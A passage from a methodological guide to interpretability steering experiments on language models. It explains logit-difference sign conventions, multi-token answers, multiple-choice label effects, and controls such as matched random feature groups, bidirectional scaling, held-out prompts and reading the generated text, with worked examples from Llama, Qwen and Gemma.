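Reversing both the order of the tokens and the order of the steered and baseline runs gives the original sign, so a reader can't work out the convention from the sign alone. The sign also depends on the multiplier. Zeroing the group raised Austin minus Texas by 1.1, so the group normally contributes about −1.1, and a table of "effects" may contain either number.

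Papers differ in what the sign of a change in logit difference means. Zhang and Nanda start from a corrupted prompt and subtract its logit difference from that of the patched run, so a positive result means the patch restored the right answer. Shih and colleagues subtract the logit of an alternative answer from that of the target answer, then subtract the unedited run's difference from the edited run's. Their target is whatever answer the intervention aims for, which could be a wrong answer to the prompt. Stoehr and colleagues tie the sign to the steering strength, since a strength of +1 should favour the right answer and −1 the wrong one.

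The term "logit difference" is ambiguous. Rushing and Nanda use it for the change in a single token's logit between two runs, with no second answer, so a paper should write out the full formula once. "Austin minus Texas, steered minus unsteered" is a good default for scaling experiments because a positive value means that steering moved the model towards the first answer.

### A token is not always an answer

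Readers usually want to compare answers, but the logit difference compares tokens, and one token can begin several answers. The token "Oklahoma" could be the state or the start of "Oklahoma City", its capital. When zeroing "Dallas Texas" raises this token's probability to 22.1%, the model may have switched to the capital of the wrong state, or it may be naming a state instead of a capital. Atlanta, another capital, also rises, which makes the first reading more likely, but only the next token would show which is correct.

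The token "The" might be the start of "The capital of Texas is Austin". If so, some of the probability that shifts from "Austin" to "The" reflects a change in wording rather than in the answer.

Different tokens may also express the same answer. The tables include Texas and TX; California, CA and Cal; and Georgia, GA and Ga. Zeroing "capital city first token" on the Sacramento question gives California 87.1%, CA 3.8% and Cal 0.5%. Researchers can add these probabilities before taking the logarithm. Using the total of 91.4% instead of California's 87.1% raises the log odds by only 0.05 here, but the correction would matter if steering made the model switch from full names to abbreviations. Llama's token for "Austin" after "Answer:" also includes the space before the word, and the version without the space is a different token with its own logit.

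Arora and colleagues' results for Qwen3 32B, a larger model, show that single tokens can be hard to interpret. This model tends to put its answer in bold, so they added the opening bold marker to the prompt. Zeroing the group "Austin Dallas capital" lowers the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%. The most likely tokens are then what appears to be the letter "O" (66.0%), "S" (16.7%) and "Sac" (11.5%). Both "S" and "Sac" could begin "Sacramento", so the logit difference "Austin" minus "Sac" would understate the model's shift towards that answer. Zeroing another group makes a bold marker the top token, at 59.8%, which suggests that the model would end the bold text without giving an answer.

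#### Scoring the whole answer

The most reliable solution is to score complete answers. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

ln p(Oklahoma City) = ln p(Oklahoma) + ln p(City, given Oklahoma)

Shih and colleagues score answers this way and include the token that marks the end of the text. Without that token, the score for "Oklahoma" would also count every answer that continues with "City". Suppose "Oklahoma" has a probability of 22%, and the model follows it with "City" 90% of the time and stops the other 10%. Then "Oklahoma City" has a probability of about 20%, and "Oklahoma" alone about 2%. If "Austin" has a probability of 52.7%, its log odds are about 1.0 against "Oklahoma City" and 3.2 against "Oklahoma" alone, ignoring the small chance that the model continues after "Austin" or "City".

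Longer answers tend to have lower scores because each extra token adds a negative number. This makes the difference in score between a short answer and a long one hard to interpret. Length has less effect on the change caused by steering, since the same two answers appear in both runs.

Many studies avoid the problem by using only questions with single-token answers, as Stoehr and colleagues did. That is sensible for a first experiment, but it excludes capitals such as Santa Fe and Salt Lake City.

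### Letters in multiple-choice questions

If the possible answers are the letters A and B, steering may change the model's preference for a letter or for the option listed first, without changing its preference for the content of either option. The logit difference between the two letters combines these effects. Measuring it again with the options swapped separates the effect of content from the effects of letter and position.

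Suppose the question offers Austin as option A and Houston as option B, and steering raises the logit of A minus the logit of B by 1.5. With the options swapped, Austin is option B, and steering raises the logit of B minus the logit of A by 0.5. If the effects add up, then

content + label = 1.5

content − label = 0.5

The content effect is therefore 1.0 and the label effect is 0.5. Testing only the first order would have overestimated the content effect by 50%. If the two results had been +1 and −1, the content effect would have been zero.

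In this design, the letter and the position always change together, so either could cause the label effect. Listing option B before option A in some prompts would distinguish them. If it doesn't matter which one causes the effect, averaging over both orders is enough. Removing the letters and comparing the words "Austin" and "Houston" directly is simpler still, if each is a single token.

### What to report beside the difference

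A few additional numbers allow readers to catch most of these problems, and all of them come from runs that the experiment needs anyway:

- **Both logits**, with the vocabulary average subtracted, in the steered and unsteered runs.
- **Both probabilities**, so that readers can see whether the two answers still account for most of the total.
- **The top five tokens** in each run, which reveal third answers, abbreviations and changes of format.
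- **The flip rate**, with the starting logit differences and the direction of the flips.
- **The spread over prompts**, preferably as one value per prompt.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping such results in one large table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each measure. The table below uses this layout for "capital city initiation", but without the logits, which Arora and colleagues don't publish.

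| Question | Capital minus state | Capital | State | Main other token | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 4.1 → 2.2 | 96.5% → 87.9% | 1.6% → 9.3% | The, 0.7% → 1.3% | No |
| Sacramento | 4.5 → 4.1 | 93.8% → 93.8% | 1.0% → 1.5% | Los, 3.2% → 2.8% | No |
| Atlanta | −0.6 → −1.6 | 33.6% → 15.9% | 62.9% → 80.9% | GA, 0.7% → 0.8% | No |

The flip rate is zero, but the logit difference falls on all three questions. On the Austin and Atlanta questions, nearly all the probability that the capital loses goes to the state. On the Sacramento question, the capital's probability doesn't change, and the small fall in the logit difference comes from California's gain.

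## Checks that separate a specific effect from general damage

Suppose scaling a group lowers the logit difference between Austin and Texas from 4.1 to 1. The group may help the model recall the capital, or the intervention may have disturbed the residual stream so much that logit differences shrank for every answer. Five checks help separate these explanations.

| Check, in order | What it rules out | What a failure looks like |
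|---|---|---|
| Scale matched random groups | Any change of this size has the same effect | The real group's effect is within the random groups' range |
| Scale the group both up and down | Damage that doesn't depend on the direction of the change | The score moves the same way at 0 and at 2 |
| Set aside guaranteed effects | The method itself produced the agreement | Only directly linked features change as predicted |
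| Use new prompts and unrelated answers | The effect is a quirk of one prompt, or affects everything | The effect disappears, or unrelated answers change as much |
| Read the generated text | The next token changed but the answer didn't | The model still gives its old answer, or writes nonsense |

The random groups come first because they show how large an effect must be to deserve further attention.

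### Matched random groups

A random group is a fair comparison only if scaling it disturbs the model about as much as scaling the real group does. It needs the same number of features, in the same layers and at the same token positions. The features also need similar activations, because most features in a purely random draw from a transcoder would be inactive.

The added vectors can still differ in length, because output vectors that point the same way add up to a longer vector than ones that don't. For three output vectors of length 1, the sum has length

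√(3 + 2 × (c₁₂ + c₁₃ + c₂₃))

where each c is the cosine similarity of one pair. The length is 3 if the vectors are parallel and about 1.7 if they are orthogonal. A group of related features may therefore add a longer vector than a random group with the same activations. One remedy is to draw many random groups and keep those whose added vector is within about 10% of the right length at each layer.

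If the real group were no different from 99 matched random groups, it would have the largest effect of the 100 only 1% of the time. Nineteen random groups are enough for a 5% threshold.

The capital-city results that Arora and colleagues published for ADAG allow a rough version of this comparison. Several groups have labels that refer to a state other than the one in the question. The table compares the effect of zeroing these groups with that of zeroing the group for the right state.

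| Logit difference | Change from the right state's group | Changes from other states' groups |
|---|---|---|
| Austin minus Texas | −1.4 | −0.1 to +0.1 (5 groups) |
| Atlanta minus Georgia | −2.0 | −0.2 to 0.0 (4 groups) |
| Sacramento minus California | +0.1 | −0.4 to +0.1 (6 groups) |
| Sacramento minus Los | −0.9 | −0.1 to +0.1 (6 groups) |

The right group has the largest effect in every row except the third, where a group labelled "Hawaii Hilo" has a larger one. This comparison is easier to pass than a proper control because Arora and colleagues had no reason to match these groups for size or activity.

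### Random directions are too easy to beat

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen designed more careful controls, although they added fixed vectors instead of multiplying activations. They arrange steering experiments in a grid. One axis is the steering strength, and the other is whether the researcher steers one feature, several features together or a random direction. They argue that researchers usually check a label in only one cell of this grid, by steering the labelled feature alone at one typical strength.

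Suppressing three Qwen features together replaced the content of recipes with placeholder text. To test whether any equally large change would do this, the researchers also steered one feature alone and 50 random directions. They chose the strengths so that all three conditions made the residual stream vector 1.5 to 1.6 times as long and turned it by the same angle. A further control, planned in advance, used five other trios of features that are active on practical tasks, with summed vectors as long as the original trio's.

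| What they steered in Qwen3-1.7B | Responses | Share with placeholder text |
|---|---|---|
| The original three features | 72 | 9.7% |
| One of the three, at a higher strength | 90 | 1.1% |
| 50 random directions | 2,400 | 0.25% |
| Five other trios of features | 360 | 0% |

The placeholder text seems specific to the original trio. However, the detector checks for unusual codes like those in that trio's output, which makes it more likely to find a difference. Between 8% and 54% of the other trios' responses broke down in more ordinary ways, such as repeating one word, compared with 4% for the original trio. The original trio therefore caused a different kind of damage rather than more damage.

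Random groups of real features are a better control for a scaling experiment than random directions. At matched strength, three Gemma features broke 58.3% of the responses to practical tasks, while random directions broke 1.7%. On Llama, suppressing the features broke 20.8%, compared with 0% for random directions. These gaps may not be specific to the chosen features, because the other Qwen trios suggest that many sets of real features would do similar damage. Later layers use the directions that real features write in and make little use of random ones.

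### A label may describe when a feature is active, not what it causes

If a group has a larger effect than the random groups, the group matters, but its label may still be wrong. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label based on the texts that activate a feature can describe when the feature is normally active (its "activation regime") without describing the feature's effect.

The clearest example is the Gemma feature steered at a coefficient of −200. AI disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1% of responses, while the share written as a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Nothing in the feature's original label suggests the shift to "we".

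A broken model can produce a similar curve. When the researchers amplified a Qwen feature labelled "metaphysical questions", philosophical vocabulary persisted at first but appeared in only 1.4% of responses at the highest strength. Nearly 89% of all responses at that strength were word loops or strings of unrelated words, so the fall did not reflect a change of subject.

### Scaling in both directions

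Multiplying a group's features by 0 or by 2 changes the residual stream by equal and opposite amounts. If the group supports an answer, the answer should become weaker at 0 and stronger at 2. General damage depends mainly on the size of the change, so it should move the logit difference in the same direction both times.

Arora and colleagues' test on harmful medical advice includes both patterns. They scaled each of 20 feature groups in Llama by 0 and by 2 and generated 50 responses at each setting. Another language model judged whether each response was harmful and whether it was coherent. Without steering, 28% of the responses were harmful and 5% were incoherent.

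| Group | Harmful at 0 | Harmful at 2 | Incoherent at 0 | Incoherent at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C9 | 12% | 90% | 7% | 13% |
| C3 | 88% | 20% | 21% | 7% |
| C16 | 0% | 52% | 0% | 9% |
| C6 | 48% | 46% | 12% | 15% |
| C1 | 56% | 38% | 12% | 10% |
| C5 | 46% | 42% | 21% | 10% |

C9, C3 and C16 move the rate in opposite directions at the two multipliers, as a specific effect should. C6, C1 and C5 raise it at both. Of all 20 groups, nine move the rate in opposite directions, ten raise it at both multipliers, one raises it only at 2, and none lowers it at both. One plausible explanation is that many unrelated changes can weaken the model's caution.

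Chance is another possible explanation. With 50 responses, an observed rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 42%. C1's 38% is within this range, and C6's two rates are only slightly above it. All the groups share one unsteered sample as their baseline, so if it happened to contain few harmful responses, most groups would seem to raise the rate. A thousand unsteered responses would narrow the range to about three percentage points either side, and generating them would take little compute.

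The coherence scores don't separate the two patterns. C6 and C1 produced incoherent text 10% to 15% of the time, but C3 did so 21% of the time at the multiplier where its effect was strongest. The scores are also approximate. Percentages based on exactly 50 responses would be multiples of 2%, but many of the published figures are not.

For a logit difference, general damage usually pulls the score towards zero, so the suspicious result is a move towards zero at both multipliers.

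Such a result still doesn't prove damage, because an answer may depend on a balance that is upset by scaling the group either up or down. Repeating the test at multipliers of 0.75 and 1.25 helps. A proportional effect shrinks to a quarter of its size. Damage that is the same in both directions scales roughly with the square of a small change, so it shrinks to about a sixteenth. If the two multipliers move the score in opposite directions, the group has a specific effect that the damage had hidden.

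### Effects that the method guarantees

Ameisen and colleagues warn that an experiment with attention frozen will almost certainly confirm a direct link in an attribution graph.

The graph computes the link from feature A to feature B as A's activation times a fixed weight. The weight depends on A's output vector, the frozen attention patterns and the vector that maps the residual stream to B's input. Suppose A's activation is 4, the weight is 0.5 and B's total input is 3. The graph then attributes 2 of those 3 units to A. If constrained patching, which holds the MLP outputs fixed, extends as far as B's layer, setting A to zero must lower B's input to 1, because the intervention repeats the graph's calculation.

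The effects after B are the real test of the graph, because the change then has to pass through the original model's MLPs. If B falls but the later features and the answer don't change as predicted, the graph has failed, even though a diagram of the results would show one confirmed link.

If the experimenter holds every MLP fixed up to the last layer, the change in the logits predicted from a direct link between a group and the answer follows from the set-up, apart from normalisation. A change in the logit difference is better evidence when several MLP layers between the group and the output are not held fixed.

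The same caution applies to the rank correlation of 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found between graph influence and ablation effects on 20 prompts. They measured each ablation effect as the change in a later feature's activation relative to its original value, and they measured influence over all paths in the graph.

The correlation is good evidence that the graphs identify the pairs of features that matter. But some of the pairs are directly linked, and these raise the correlation without providing a test. Reporting them separately from pairs linked only through other features would make the correlation much more informative. The measure also ignores signs, so a feature that rose when the graph predicted a fall would still count as a success. And it covers only effects on other features, so it doesn't show how well a graph predicts a change in logit difference.

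Freezing attention doesn't always hide much of the effect of steering. In a study of refusals, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that freezing attention reduced the performance of steering vectors by only 8.83% across three model families.

### New prompts

Held-out prompts are prompts that were not used to choose the group or the multiplier. They can differ from the original prompt in the city, the wording or the question itself. If an effect persists with a new city but not with new wording, it may depend on the template.

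Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen repeated their Qwen disclaimer experiment on eight held-out questions. At coefficients of −1000, −500, 0, 500 and 1000, disclaimers appeared in 0%, 8%, 23%, 2% and 0% of the responses. As on the original questions, the rate was highest without steering and fell with steering in either direction, but the peak was 23% rather than 87.5%.

Scaling a group of features may have no effect on a new prompt either because the features are inactive there or because they are active but don't influence the answer. Only the second case contradicts the claim that the group supports such answers in general. Listing the group's activations next to each logit difference shows which case applies.

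### Unrelated answers

A specific intervention should leave other answers mostly alone, and Stoehr and colleagues make this part of their definition of success.

Scaling the Texas group on "What is the capital of France?" and comparing the logits of Paris and France is a weak test for general damage. The Texas features are probably inactive on that question, so a multiplier has almost no effect. Nearly any group would pass, including one that causes severe damage on the Dallas question.

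A fairer test uses the same added vector on both questions. The researcher saves (α − 1) × (a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …) from the Dallas question and adds it to the residual stream at the matching layers and positions of the other prompts. The table gives invented results for a Texas group.

| Question and logit difference | If the effect is specific | If it is general damage |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas: Austin minus Texas | −3.0 | −3.0 |
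| Chicago: Springfield minus Illinois | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| France: Paris minus France | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| 18 + 24: 42 minus 18 | 0.0 | −1.9 |

The unrelated questions should have logit differences similar to the original question's before steering. Damage that shrinks every difference by the same proportion causes a smaller absolute change when the starting difference is small.

The experimenter should also decide in advance which answers count as unrelated to each group. A "say a capital" group should affect the questions about Chicago and France, so a change there would support its label. If scaling the Texas group caused the same change, that would suggest its effect isn't specific.

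### Reading the generated text

A logit difference usually describes one token, but claims about steering often concern what a model writes, which that token may not reflect. For example, after steering, a model might start with "Texas" but continue with "'s capital is Austin".

AxBench, a benchmark by Wu, Arora, Geiger and colleagues (2025), evaluates steering only by the generated text. The steered model must follow an ordinary instruction while including a given concept, such as baseball. A language model gives the response separate scores from 0 to 2 for concept use, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Steering with sparse autoencoders scored lower than simple baselines and much lower than asking for the concept in the prompt.

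Jørgensen and Hansen replied in May 2026 that this result understated how well the autoencoders could steer. They chose features of Gemma 2 9B by comparing when each one was active with users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also tuned the strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all of them. With these changes, steering came close to AxBench's score for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting.

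The two results are compatible. Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches between features and tags, so they tested concepts that have a good feature. A user who starts with a concept may not find one. Neither result shows whether a group contributes to a particular next token, because a feature can play a role in a computation and still work poorly for changing the subject of a text.

Jørgensen and Hansen's study also allows a rough comparison between next-token scores and ratings of generated text. One of their filters was an "output score", which uses the model's next-token predictions to estimate how well a feature steers. Filtering by this score improved the ratings only modestly, and features chosen without it still steered better than random ones.

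The medical-advice results suggest a similar gap. Arora and colleagues computed each group's attribution to the first token of the response, then correlated it with the rate of harmful responses across reworded versions of the question. Four groups had correlations of at least 0.70 in absolute value. Scaling C3 and C9 moved the rate in opposite directions, while scaling C5 and C12 raised it at both multipliers. A strong correlation with a first-token measure therefore did not guarantee a clear effect on the text.

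Cheng and colleagues extend the logit difference to a whole response. They compare the steered model's top token with the unsteered model's at each position, then average the logit difference over the positions where the two tokens differ.

#### Automatic coherence checks miss repetition

Someone should still read a sample of the text, preferably without knowing which responses come from the steered model, because automatic checks can miss damage. Common checks look for very short responses or a single word repeated many times. On the Qwen disclaimer feature at a coefficient of 500, such a check found no broken responses, but vocabulary variety had fallen to 46% of its usual level. Only 12 of 96 responses had a varied vocabulary and no repeated five-word phrase, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

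Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measure variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. They advise against relying on the text's probability under the unsteered model. Repeated phrases are easy to predict, so text stuck in a loop can score better on that measure than text with a coherent change of style.

### Paths that are normally dormant

An intervention can pass all five checks and still work through a path the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this problem for patching along a single direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*

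Imagine two orthogonal directions of length 1. Direction u differs by 2 units between prompts about Texas and prompts about California, but no later layer reads it. Direction w strongly affects the answer, but it has the same value on both kinds of prompt. A researcher patches along the direction halfway between them:

v = (u + w) ÷ √2

The prompts differ by 2 ÷ √2, or about 1.4, along v, so patching adds 1.4v, which equals 1 unit of u plus 1 unit of w. The unit of w changes the answer, and the researcher concludes that v carries the model's information about the state. But in ordinary runs, u has no effect on the answer and w carries no information about the state. Makelov and colleagues found examples of this in language models, on tasks that involve identifying names and recalling facts.

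Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed the diagnosis in a published reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the examples found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what counts as a good explanation, and the arithmetic of the example is correct either way.

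Scaling a neuron towards zero carries less of this risk, because it removes something the neuron added on that prompt. Negative and large multipliers carry more, because they can push later features past thresholds that those features never reach on ordinary text. A researcher can check for this by listing the later features that respond. If the effect depends on features that are inactive both in the unsteered run and on similar prompts, it is weak evidence of how the model normally answers.

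### Backup components

The opposite error is to dismiss a group because ablating it changes little, when a backup component has taken over its role. Researchers have observed such backups even in models trained without any form of dropout.

Suppose a group adds 2 to the logit difference, and a backup adds 1.5 only when the group is silent.

| α | Group | Backup | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
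| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | +2 |

Ablating the features gives an apparent contribution of 0.5, while doubling them gives the true contribution of 2. A much larger effect from scaling by 2 than from scaling by 0 is therefore a reason to look for a backup that compensates for the ablation. Holding later components at their unsteered values during ablation would also reveal the backup, because it could not respond and the logit difference would fall by the full 2.

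Ablating the group and its suspected backup together is another option, but the larger change to the model can itself cause more damage. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran into this problem on Llama. Suppressing three features together broke 20.8% of the responses to practical tasks, while suppressing one of them at the same coefficient broke none. The remaining features may have compensated when only one was suppressed, or the combined vector may have done more damage because it was longer. When the researchers made the single feature's vector as long as the combined one, it broke 12.5% of the responses. With only 24 responses in each condition, the difference between 12.5% and 20.8% is too small to show that the combination mattered.
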